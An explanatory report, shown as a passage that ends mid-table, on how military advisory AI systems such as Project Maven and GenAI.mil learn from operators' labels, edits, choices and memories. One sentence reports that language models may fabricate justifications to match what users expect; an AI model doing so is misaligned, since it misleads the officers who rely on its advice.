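# How military advisory AI systems learn from their users, and who controls what they learn

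## What military advisory systems are and where their learning is stored

A military advisory system is an AI system whose output informs a human decision but does not itself fire a weapon or set off any other action. It may mark a vehicle in a satellite image, rank a list of buildings by interest, or summarize forty intelligence reports in a page. Most of the literature calls such software a decision support system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s and says the early ones relied on intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the simple example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such software gives the same answer to the same input until a programmer rewrites it.

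Newer systems learn their rules from data, some of which can come from their users. When an analyst rejects a suggested target or rewrites a drafted paragraph, the correction can change what the system offers the next analyst.

### Advice and weapons

An advisory system gives a person a name, a paragraph or a box on an image, and that person decides what to do next, if anything. US policy defines autonomous weapons, by contrast, by how little the human does after activation. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which describes a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets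 or target groups that an operator has selected, so the two kinds of weapon differ in who judges the target.

A system's technical sophistication does not determine whether it is advisory. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, makes this point about the American definitions and adds that international forums have not agreed on any. The same sort of model can therefore be used in a weapon or in an advisory system. Wood and colleagues describe a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with an image-recognition algorithm that reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames and can lock on to fixed targets without an operator. Similar software that showed its results to an analyst would be an advisory system. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) also separates decision support from physical control, such as a missile's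 terminal guidance.

The directive's definition may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should cover the software that picks targets and directs weapons. Their proposed wording would still exclude advisory systems, because it requires the software to act without further human intervention. But they also want to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which, read broadly, might include some advisory systems.

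We can infer little about how much the human contributes from the fact that a system is not defined as a weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that having a person "in the loop" of such a system does not guarantee good judgement. They also cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting work, so advice given long before a strike can shape it.

### Three kinds of adviser

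An image detector takes a picture or a video frame and returns boxes, each with a class name and a score, such as "launcher, 0.69". Project Maven, the US programme that began with drone video, is the best-known source of such detectors. A user can check the output by looking at the picture, if it is sharp enough.

A ranking system takes records about many people or sites and returns a number for each. According to press accounts summarised by Nadibaidze and colleagues, Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, collected call and location metadata from Pakistan's mobile network, searched it for patterns of travel and contact, and scored people, with high scores for suspected couriers of terrorist groups. Israel's Lavender, for people, and Habsora ("the Gospel" in English), for buildings and other sites, are reportedly ranking systems too. Examining a photograph more closely cannot settle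 whether such a score is right, because a photograph does not record membership of a group.

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can draft, summarise and answer questions. It may be used through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, or through a product such as Donovan, which Scale AI markets as a chatbot that customers can fine-tune on classified data. Language models typically fail by stating false things confidently, and Probasco and colleagues add that they may fabricate a justification to match what the user expects.

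Real products combine these types of system. Palantir says MetaConstellation runs vision models on imagery and language models on text feeds within a single platform. Distinguishing the types is still useful because, as Wood and colleagues argue, a criticism of one often does not apply to another.

### What training does

Training a system means correcting it repeatedly with arithmetic. A toy launcher detector might check whether an object is long and whether its engine is warm. Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each has a weight, a number for how strongly it points to a launcher. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, a long, warm object gets a sum of s = 0.8. The detector then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives 0.69.

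An analyst decides that the object is a fuel truck. The example goes into training with a label, the answer that the training program treats as correct, in this case 0 for "not a launcher". The program then changes each weight by a small step, say 0.5, times the gap between label and score, times the feature:

0.5 × (0 − 0.69) × 1 = −0.345

The weights fall to 0.155 and −0.045, and the same object now scores 0.53.

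The next long, warm object will also score 0.53, even if it is a launcher, because the correction changed the scoring rule rather than a single entry in a list. The calculation used the analyst's label, not the ground truth, so the weights would have moved by the same amount if the analyst had been wrong.

Models in practical use have millions or billions of weights and learn from a great many examples, so nobody can point to a single weight that stores "fuel truck". Language models learn by the same kind of correction, but their labels come from ordinary text. The program hides the next word, the model assigns it a probability, and the program adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as one headquarters' reports.

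### Four places to keep a lesson

Outsiders know little about how military products work internally. Probasco and colleagues had no exact information on the inner workings of the products they reviewed, and Nadibaidze and colleagues found that it is often hard to tell which technologies a system contains. Most of the detail on where such systems could store what they learn comes from civilian research.

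An advisory system can store what it learns in its model's weights. *Learning to Remember*, a 2026 survey, finds that memory inside a model is tightly integrated with the model's operation but harder to inspect and edit than memory outside it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that such memory is hard to audit, hard to delete from and expensive to update, which is why most deployed agents rely on external stores. Adapters are a middle option. They are small trained modules that engineers attach to a base model whose own weights stay fixed. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes them as modular and reversible, and removing an adapter restores the base model.

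A second store is a collection of documents and saved notes. Before the model answers, the software searches this collection and adds relevant passages to the model's input. If someone replaces an outdated order in the collection, the answers can change the same day.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how much a system can learn this way without changes to its weights. The test used 97 simulated bank-customer tasks, with four attempts at each and about 700 policy documents to search. After every attempt, the model wrote a short rule (when this happens, do that) into an external memory, which it could search on later attempts. When told only whether each attempt was right or wrong, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did with the documents alone. When it was also shown the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often.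 Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 also each did better with the memory the other had built than with no memory at all. A force that replaces one supplier's model with another's might therefore be able to transfer its lessons, including any mistaken ones.

These gains are large, but the researchers work for the company that makes the memory product. Their feedback also came from an automatic grader that made no errors, and no operations room has such a grader.

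Standing instructions are a third place where learning is stored. The supplier or the armed force writes them once, and the software adds them to the start of every request to a language model. They might tell the model to cite a source for each claim, use a particular report format, or avoid estimating casualties. Conventional image detectors have no such instructions. Lessons from users enter the instructions when somebody reads the complaints and edits the text. A single line can matter a good deal. In the bank experiment, the instructions said that the policy documents took priority wherever they conflicted with the memory, which was supposed to prevent a wrong lesson from overriding the written policy.

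The last store is the threshold, the cut-off that decides which outputs reach the screen. The fuel truck that scored 0.69 would appear with a threshold of 0.6 but not with one of 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would therefore spare analysts this false alarm, as would the retraining that lowered the truck's score to 0.53. Unlike retraining, the higher threshold also hides everything else that scores between 0.6 and 0.7, including launchers, but a person can lower it again in a second. Users may control this store directly, since Palantir claims that MetaConstellation sends automatic notifications based on rules that users define.

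### Frozen, batch and continuous learning

A frozen model keeps the weights it had on the day of release. With batch updating, the model in use stays frozen while engineers elsewhere train a successor on collected records and release it as a new version. A continuously learning model changes while people are using it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats both kinds of change as a problem for whoever vouches for the system, because the model may stop behaving as it did when it passed its tests. The paper proposes monitoring, periodic re-testing and configuration control, which means keeping a strict record of which version is running where.

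*Train the Trainers* (2026), a proposal for AI-assisted mental-health support among soldiers in the field, keeps all learning out of live conversations. It fine-tunes the model offline on batches of pooled information and puts the result into the next version, which suits networks with no outside connection. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) instead proposes machines that keep learning in the field. The device stores cases that lie slightly outside its training and that it has verified as successes, without a label from an operator. This design is for physical machines, not advisers. Although the device keeps learning, its base model stays frozen and new cases go into a separate layer, because training the base model on new material can erase older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

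A system can keep learning while its model is frozen, as happened in the bank experiment with Mistral Large, so "the model is frozen" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. It is more useful to know which of the four stores can change during use, and who can change them.

### Reading without learning

The same distinction explains why a model does not learn from the classified reports it processes. When an analyst pastes a secret report into a language model, the software turns the text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate an answer, without changing the weights. The report is held in the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) classes the context window as working memory, separate from the weights and from external storage. Once the session closes, the model retains nothing of the report. The weights change only in a training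 run, which someone has to decide to start.

Until this year, the Pentagon apparently let AI models read classified data but not learn from it. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported this in March 2026 and said the Pentagon was now working on secure environments in which companies could train military versions of their models on such data. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces a passage that describes this as a new development with its own security risks. The account relies on one unnamed defence official.

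In the meantime, the software around the model may store secrets by logging the report or by saving a summary to a memory that a colleague's session later retrieves. The logs can also eventually become training data.

### The loop and the people in it

A user's response changes later advice by way of seven steps, which the fuel truck can illustrate.

1. Output: the detector marks an object "launcher, 0.69".
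2. Human response: the analyst accepts, rejects, corrects or ignores it.
3. Record: the software logs that response, or doesn't. Probasco and colleagues recommend routine logging of how units use these systems and how well they work.
4. Selection: someone chooses which records are fit to learn from and which label each one gets.
5. Update: engineers retrain the weights, or somebody changes the documents, the instructions or the threshold.
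6. Test: testers compare the new version with the old one, on examples that neither met in training.
7. Release: an authority approves the new version, users receive it, and their responses start the loop again.

Batch updates to a model's weights would follow this full sequence, but a shared memory can take a much shorter route. In the bank experiment, automatic filters screened each new rule and no person curated the store. Tablan and colleagues list a new evaluation and safety cycle among the burdens of every weight update. Updating memory presumably takes less work partly because nobody runs that cycle. A mistaken correction could then reach the next user without any tester checking it.

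Six parties have a stake in the loop, and judging by their jobs, they want different things from it. The operator wants correct output quickly, with few false alarms and no extra paperwork. Correcting the system takes the operator's time and mostly benefits other people later. The commander wants clarity, foresight and a system that keeps behaving as it did in training. Probasco and colleagues propose that commanders set the criteria for continued use and stop using the system when conditions change.

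The data owner, the agency or unit that controls the imagery, intercepts and reports, wants to limit where they go. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 suggests the terms such an owner may set, though it covers software development and not intelligence advice. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, suppliers of approved AI coding services must guarantee by contract that government data and prompts will not train models outside the department. The supplier has strong commercial reasons to want those records, since they show where its product fails, and to want the freedom to update the product as it chooses. The tester needs a version that stays unchanged long enough to measure. The Department of Defense (2025), in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, wants testers involved from the start of development because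 continuous refinement requires ongoing evaluation.

Another group is the people described in the data, such as the driver of the fuel truck or the phone subscriber with a score. They have an interest in not being mistaken for someone else. They can't see the output or the label and have no way to correct either, so one of the other five groups has to make any correction on their behalf.

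## How operators' responses are recorded

A system can learn from its users only what a person or program has recorded. An analyst may spend five minutes comparing video frames before concluding that a "launcher" is a fuel truck, and the software may store only one click. Armed forces seem to have published little about their own records, so much of the following account of how human input enters a system is inferred from civilian products and from how the work is done. The public evidence on two American programmes, Project Maven and GenAI.mil, comes after that account.

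### Labels made before deployment

People start teaching an image detector before any operator uses it. A labeller draws a box around an object in an image and picks its class from a list. Allen (2020), in *Understanding AI Technology*, a guide for Pentagon officials, gives a rule of thumb of at least 5,000 labelled examples per class for decent performance, so a detector with forty classes would need about 200,000. Armed forces can rarely download such examples. Whitty (2022), in *The Battle with Data*, notes that there are thousands or even millions of labelled pictures of birds and stop signs, while labelled data from military sensors is scarce.

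The record holds the box the labeller drew and the class they chose. It usually leaves out doubt, because a labeller who hesitated between "launcher" and "fuel truck" picks from the same list as one who was sure. It also leaves out anything the labeller overlooked, so training treats that part of the image as empty. In Project Maven, the model confidently detected vehicles that expert labellers had missed, according to Reza Ghanadan, an engineer at Google, which worked on the project. He is quoted in a student essay published by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

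Labellers at least know that they are training a system, since that is the job. Operators often have less reason to think about it.

### Confirming, rejecting and reclassifying

Once a detector is in use, its users' responses can also become labels. Roboflow, a civilian company that sells computer-vision software, has a simple version of this. In its *Detections feedback in Vision Events*, users mark each event as correct, incorrect or inconclusive, then filter for the incorrect and inconclusive ones and send them to retraining. Without the "inconclusive" option, an unsure user would have to guess or skip the question. Reclassifying is more informative than rejecting because the user also supplies the right answer.

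These buttons appear only on objects the detector has marked. If the detector misses a launcher, the miss is not recorded unless the analyst can draw a new box.

Users may not realise that their clicks are labels. Allen's guide explains that online shoppers label data for a recommendation engine by buying or not buying what it shows them. An analyst's clicks could label data in the same way. An analyst who dismisses a box marking a possible launcher, just to clear the screen before a briefing, would then unintentionally label the object as not a launcher.

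### One rejected detection

In the toy example of the fuel truck, the detector marked an object "launcher, 0.69" and an analyst rejected it. The barest possible record of that would be:

*Detection 4471: no.*

A developer who later reads this line can tell only that somebody rejected something. If nobody kept the image, the line is useless for training. Even with the image, the reason for the "no" is unclear. The object may be a fuel truck or a shadow, or it may be a real launcher that a colleague has already reported, that lies outside the unit's area, or that has a badly drawn box around it.

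Suppose the analyst answered "no" because it was a duplicate report of a real launcher. If the developers turn every "no" into the label 0, the training step is the same as it was for the fuel truck. The next launcher of that kind then scores 0.53, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so no analyst will see it.

A usable record needs more fields. The ones below are an illustration and do not reproduce any armed force's form.

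| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Frame, sensor, time of capture | Software |
| Box | Position in the frame | Software |
| Output | "Launcher", 0.69 | Software |
| Version | Model 3.2, threshold 0.6 | Software |
| Response | Rejected | Analyst |
| Correct class | Fuel truck | Analyst |
| Reason | Wrong class (other choices: nothing there, duplicate, not relevant, bad box, cannot tell) | Analyst |
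| Confidence | 80 percent | Analyst |
| Evidence on screen | Two later frames, one delivery schedule | Software |
| Reviewer | Imagery analyst, day shift | Software |
| Later check | Patrol saw a fuel truck two days later | Another person |
| Permitted use | May train models on the secret network | Data owner |

Several of these entries can change what the detector learns. With the confidence field, developers could train on a label of 0.2 instead of 0, because the analyst left a 20 percent chance that the object was a launcher. The correction to each weight would then be 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.69) = −0.245, instead of the −0.345 from a bare "no". The evidence field shows whether the detector could have got the answer right from the frame alone. If the analyst relied on the delivery schedule and the frame is a blur, training on it would teach the detector to classify blurry objects as fuel trucks.

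Analysts in an operations room don't want to fill in forms. The software can fill in half of the fields, so the analyst only has to click and answer three questions. But if the answers take ten seconds per detection, they take up fifty minutes of a shift with 300 detections. Asking for the full record on a sample of detections would probably be wiser than demanding it every time and getting careless answers. The automatic fields are also limited, because software can log which documents were open but not which one the analyst found persuasive.

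### Edited texts

A user can respond to a language model's text by rating it or editing it. A rating covers the whole text, so a thumbs-down on a summary of forty reports does not identify the false sentence. An edit shows exactly what changed, but not why. If a staff officer deletes a casualty estimate, the estimate may have been wrong, too highly classified for the readers or unwelcome to the commander. Developers can pair the draft with the edited version for preference training, which trains a model to produce outputs like those people chose over alternatives. The model would learn to leave out such estimates whatever the officer's reason was.

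Often the software never receives the edit, because the officer pastes the draft into a word processor and finishes it there. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, an unnamed Pentagon official said that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write corps and division operations orders for Latin America and the Caribbean in about six weeks, when the work usually takes nine to twelve months. Staff must have rejected and rewritten a great deal of text in those weeks, and those edits might have served as feedback. The official's account does not cover whether anyone kept the rejected versions, or told the staff that those versions might be used to train a model.

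### Choices among plans

When a system offers plans A, B and C and the staff choose B, the natural record is that they preferred B to A and C. This leaves out their reason, which may have little to do with the quality of the plans. A bridge might be down, or the commander might have announced a similar plan the day before. The record also doesn't show whether B was a good plan or just the least bad of three poor ones. If the staff reject all three and write their own, the software may record nothing.

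Military users already make choices of this sort in software. Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform that US commands use for targeting and planning. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user selects an asset for a strike and can then order the strike. Each selection could serve as a preference record, though CSIS does not report that anyone uses it as one. An officer picking an aircraft under time pressure is unlikely to think of the choice as teaching the system.

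### Reports of what happened afterwards

A later report can show that the machine and the analyst were both wrong. If a patrol walks up to the object and finds a fuel truck, developers have something close to ground truth. But somebody has to work out that the patrol's report concerns detection 4471. This is difficult because the report comes days later, possibly on another network, and its author was writing for a commander and had no reason to mention the detection.

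Maven Smart System might make the link easier, because according to CSIS the user who ordered a strike can watch its effects through surveillance feeds, but what the user sees still needs interpretation. Whitty puts battle damage assessment among the tasks with a large human and social element, since it involves judging what a strike did to the adversary, so the "outcome" in the record may be another analyst's opinion. Maintenance is an easier case because a mechanic can open up a part and look, which nobody can do with an enemy unit's morale. The Modern War Institute essay *Big Data at War* describes a study in which US Special Operations Command tried out algorithms that predict faults in its aircraft.

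For outputs that nobody acted on, there is usually no later report of any kind.

### Project Maven, 2017 and after

Project Maven is the military feedback system with the longest public history. Before the project was officially approved, a colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who would lead it, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. According to Lawfare, the demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up the project in April 2017 with the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017).

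Labelling images was the first step. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people had individually labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and that the Maven team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. He did not say who these people were, but some may have been serving analysts. A photograph in Air Force Special Operations Command's *New Artificial Intelligence technology assists Air Commandos with decision-making* shows two intelligence analysts at a data-tagging course in Florida in August 2017, though the caption does not mention Maven.

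*Big Data at War* describes how the video travelled. Maven's engineers bought large hard drives and mailed them to units, which copied their richest data onto the drives and sent them to Tampa, Florida. Handlers there moved the data to a repository, and reviewers selected from it. Handlers then moved the selected data to a platform where labellers cleaned and catalogued it. The data went back onto portable drives and on to a laboratory that developed the algorithms. At any moment the team had fifty or more drives in circulation. A correction sent this way would have taken a long time to get back to the analyst who made it.

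The team therefore also tried a more direct approach, which it called "field to learn", and sent software engineers to the units after fielding the system. It had already shown early versions to drone-video analysts during labelling, and Allen says their reactions helped developers avoid mistakes.

Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports the best-known result. In a trial at an undisclosed site in the Middle East, the software identified people, cars and buildings in video from a small ScanEagle drone correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and around 80 percent of the time after just over a week. The team had refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, explained that the training video came from other places, and that the new site might have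 more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. When the software mislabelled something, the analyst was supposed to correct it to help it learn.

This account suggests that the full loop worked in about a week, but the evidence is weak. Shanahan was describing his own project, and the account does not cover how a correction got from the analyst's screen into training, how the team measured accuracy, or how much of the gain came from corrections. For example, raising the detection threshold removes false detections, which can make a detector look more accurate even though it has learned nothing.

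*Big Data at War* reports worse early results, with accuracy of only around 50 percent and many false detections. Maven's representatives tried to retrain algorithms at remote bases using input from users, but this went badly. The essay attributes much of the trouble to older systems that the algorithms did not fit into, and the team eventually bought a better interface from a commercial vendor. General Richard Clarke, who co-wrote the essay, headed the command whose units first used Maven and was enthusiastic about the project, which makes the admission more credible. The two accounts may concern different units and weeks.

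Much of the special operators' feedback to the engineers consisted of requests for software features, which could not have been used as training labels. For example, they wanted alerts about activity near the area on screen, and a way to click on a dot and create a target number.

### Maven in 2025 and 2026

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over much of Maven in January 2023, including its computer-vision models. The Pentagon's chief AI office received another part. A Pentagon "Super Intelligence Office" now supports Maven Smart System, according to Soldier Systems Daily. Different organisations can therefore be responsible for the detections and for the screens on which people respond to them.

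Paid labelling is the best-documented part of the present arrangement. In July 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) gave Scale AI a one-year contract to label data for Maven (NGA, *Contract Announcements*). A much larger programme, Sequoia, followed, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that the start-up Enabled Intelligence won it in September 2025, and NGA officials told Breaking Defense that it was the US government's largest data-labelling project to date. *NGA announces $708M data labeling RFP* (NGA, 2024) says the contract will "integrate directly into analytic workflows for operational use". This might mean that analysts' corrections go to the contractor's labellers, but the agency did not explain the phrase.

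The evidence on analysts themselves is vaguer. In May 2025 Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, spoke of their role in making the models more accurate but did not explain how they do this (ExecutiveGov, 2025). He also wanted models for behaviours as well as equipment (Defense One, 2025), and those will be harder to give feedback on. An analyst can correct a mislabelled truck with one box and one word, but to correct "this unit is preparing to move", they would have to point to a series of images and explain what is wrong with the interpretation.

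Whitworth did confirm, in MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), that NGA was starting to train leading commercial models on its own reports. Analysts wrote these reports as finished products for other readers, and an analyst who wrote one ten years ago could not have known that it would become training material.

No public source seems to describe what Maven Smart System stores when an operator rejects a detection, whether it prompts the operator for a reason, who receives the record, or whether the record is ever used to train a model. CSIS lists six baseline capabilities from Palantir's documentation, including computer-vision detections and target management. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include collecting corrections.

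A bare "no" from a Maven user is especially weak evidence for two reasons. Planners can choose which datasets they see and even program their own displays, as Breaking Defense reports, so two people rejecting the same detection may have looked at different things. And the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that Maven has improved its models to match or exceed human performance in detection. If that is true even some of the time, some rejections are the analyst's mistakes. Developers need the evidence and the later check to find out which.

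Recording may improve. A January 2026 strategy directs the Pentagon's components to make their data centrally available for AI training, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). That would help only if the components collect operators' responses. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a Finnish dissertation by a former naval officer, lists feedback and annotation by operators among the things that military AI still needs to build on to be effective.

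### GenAI.mil and the agents its users write

GenAI.mil gives far more people a way to shape what an advisory system tells them. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform handles sensitive but unclassified information. By July 2, 2026, it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). MeriTalk reported 1.5 million later that month, probably from an older count.

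Users can also build agents, which are versions of the model set up for one task, with their own instructions and often their own documents. The ChatGPT version offers files, projects and "custom GPTs". Senior officials told MeriTalk that the department had created more than 100,000 task-specific agents. Levin's *AI AND THE DOD* appears to reproduce a department statement that puts the number at "hundreds of thousands" after five months. Neither source defines an agent or estimates how many are in regular use.

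Writing an agent's instructions is a form of teaching. If a supply sergeant builds an agent to check fuel requests and tells it to assume that each truck burns 40 litres an hour, everyone who uses the agent gets answers based on that figure. If the figure came from an outdated manual, the answers are wrong from the first day. A bad line in the instructions can affect every answer the agent gives, while one bad label among 5,000 has little effect on a detector. Because the model's weights stay the same, nobody checks the line as part of retraining. A unit might have its own check on agents, but the public accounts of GenAI.mil do not describe one.

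In one respect this is the best-recorded route, because the platform has to keep the exact words of the instruction to use them. But the sergeant doesn't have to add where the figure came from, how sure of it they were or when it should expire. A colleague who opens the agent a year later, after the sergeant has moved to another post, may never read the instruction or know that it shapes the agent's answers. The Marine Corps' AI lead expects wider access soon for users who can write scripts and build more advanced automations, so some instructions may end up outside the platform.

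So far the stakes may be modest. Christina Dance, an adviser at the software company Workday, told MeriTalk that the department was using agents for paperwork and keeping them away from "the pointy end of the spear". But Workday sells administrative software, and the operations orders from XVIII Airborne Corps suggest that generative AI, at least, is already used for more than administrative work.

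Press coverage of GenAI.mil does not show whether users' prompts, ratings or agent instructions are also used to train the suppliers' models. That depends on the platform's data-use terms.

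## How recorded input changes the model

A recorded correction affects the advice users receive only once someone uses it. Developers can retrain the model on it, or someone can leave the model as it is and put the lesson into a document, an instruction or a threshold.

### Retraining on corrected examples

In supervised retraining, the program makes the same kind of correction that lowered the toy detector's score for the fuel truck from 0.69 to 0.53, but repeats it over many labelled examples. It measures how wrong the model is with a single number, called the loss. For a detector like this, the loss on an example is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the labelled answer. Before the correction, the detector gave the labelled answer, "not a launcher", a probability of 0.31, so the loss was 1.17. Afterwards the probability was 0.47 and the loss was about 0.75. If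 the detector had been 99 percent sure that the truck was a launcher, the loss would have been 4.6. The same formula applies to a language model, where the labelled answer is the next word.

The program corrects each weight by multiplying the step size by the gap between label and score, and then by the feature, because this moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It repeats the calculation over the whole set of examples, often several times. Engineers call each full pass an epoch.

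Someone has to decide which corrections go into the set and how much each one counts. Suppose reviewers have checked 100 images of long, warm objects and found 90 launchers and 10 fuel trucks. The toy detector registers only length and engine heat, so it has to give all 100 objects the same score. The total loss is lowest when that score equals the share of launchers, 0.9, and training will settle there. But the analysts are tired of fuel trucks, so the developers count each truck w times. The score then settles at

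90 / (90 + 10w)

With w = 5 this gives 0.64, and with w = 9 it gives 0.5. If the threshold is 0.6, any w above 6 removes all ninety launchers from the screen as well as all ten trucks. The developers need to add a third feature, such as a fuel hose, because no weighting can separate objects that match on the two features the model uses.

Leaving an example out of training is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the developers train only on rejected detections, every label is 0 and the detector learns to call nothing a launcher, so they have to mix in confirmed launchers and examples from earlier training. It makes sense to give a correction extra weight if a patrol has confirmed it or a second analyst agreed with it. Volume is a worse reason, but unless the developers set a limit, an analyst who corrects 300 detections gets thirty times the total weight of a colleague who corrects ten.

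### Training on preferences

Many of the writing tasks a headquarters gives a language model have no single right answer, but an officer can still say which of two summaries is better. Preference training uses these choices to adjust the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes preference training as the typical second stage, after supervised fine-tuning.

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each output a number r, its reward, and assumes that only the difference between two rewards affects which output people choose:

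P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the same logistic function that turned the detector's sum into a score. Suppose 100 officers each compare summaries A and B, and 80 choose A. The best-fitting reward gap is the one for which the formula returns 0.8:

r_A − r_B = ln(80/20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Only the gap has a meaning. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as 101.39 and 100.

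Eight choices out of ten would give the same gap of 1.39, but with much less certainty. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval would run from −0.2 to 2.9, so most officers might in fact prefer B. With 80 out of 100, the interval runs from 0.9 to 1.9.

The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If B beats a third summary, C, by 80 to 20, the two gaps add up to 2.77, and A should beat C about 94 times in 100. This works only if the officers judge all three summaries on one scale. If they prefer A to B because it is shorter, and B to C because it cites better sources, the prediction may be wrong.

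Developers can't collect 100 choices for every text a model might write, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the reward from the text. In reinforcement learning, the advisory model then writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and the program adjusts the advisory model's weights to make high-scoring drafts more likely.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, because otherwise training can drift towards odd texts that the reward model overrates. The size of the penalty, β, also determines how strongly a majority preference affects what the model writes. If a model can write only summary A or summary B and starts by writing each half the time, training brings the odds of A to e^(1.39/β) to 1. With β = 1, the model writes A 80 percent of the time, which matches the share of officers who preferred it. With β = 0.5, it writes A 94 percent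 of the time and B, which a fifth of the officers preferred, only 6 percent of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and the fresh drafts. For each recorded pair, the program compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. It puts the following quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward gap:

β × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

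Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training writes A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the original model does. The program adjusts the weights until the formula fits the officers' choices as well as possible. In the two-summary example, DPO ends at the same 80 or 94 percent. With either method, a summary that officers chose because it agreed with the commander counts as the better one.

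### Changing the advice and leaving the weights alone

Documents, saved notes, instructions and thresholds can change the advice without any training. Retrieval, the search that adds stored passages to the model's input, also lets the system show the user where an answer came from. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that does this, made by EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models to run on military laptops and other local hardware. The user selects a document, asks a question and gets an answer with links to the passages. If the answer is bad, the user can check whether the document was wrong or the model misread it.

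An instruction affects every request, whereas a passage or a memory affects a request only when the search finds it. The table compares these methods with retraining. Its entries are inferences from how each method works, not results from a common test.

| Method | Time until advice changes | Undoing a mistake | Tracing advice to its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised retraining | Hours or days, plus testing | Restore the old version, which also loses the good lessons | Hard, because all the examples share the same weights |
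| Training an adapter | Minutes or hours, plus testing | Remove the adapter | Hard, though testers can compare answers with and without it |
| Preference training | Hours or days, plus collecting choices and testing | Restore the old version | Hard, and the choices may have no recorded reason |
| Retrieval | Minutes | Replace the document | Easy if the software logs the passages |
| Memory | Seconds | Delete the entry and anything derived from it | Easy if the software logs the entry and its author |
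| Instructions | Minutes | Restore the old text | Partial: the wording is known, its effect on one answer is not |
| Threshold | Seconds | Reset the number | Easy |

The fast methods are also the easiest to reverse, so they suit facts that change every week, such as which bridges are open. They can't teach a detector to tell a launcher from a fuel truck, which requires retraining.

### Language models trained on doctrine

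Training recipes and results have been published for two military language models. Both models learned mainly from documents, so the results provide evidence about retraining but little about learning from operators.

The first is TRACLM, from the US Army's Research and Analysis Center. The centre had used a small open model to summarise documents during a large Army experiment, but the model struggled with Army jargon (Ruiz and Sell, 2024, *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*). The team downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications and trained three generations of models on them. It tested the models partly on 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point and officer courses.

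| Version | Base model | Training material | Officer questions, % | General knowledge, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v1 | RedPajama, 3 billion weights | Lightly cleaned doctrine | 31 | 24 |
| TRACLM-v2 | Llama 2, 7 billion | Better-cleaned doctrine, then 52,000 general questions and answers | 58 | 45 |
| TRACLM-v3 | Mistral, 7 billion | About 500,000 questions and answers made from doctrine, mixed with 300,000 general ones | 70 | 61 |

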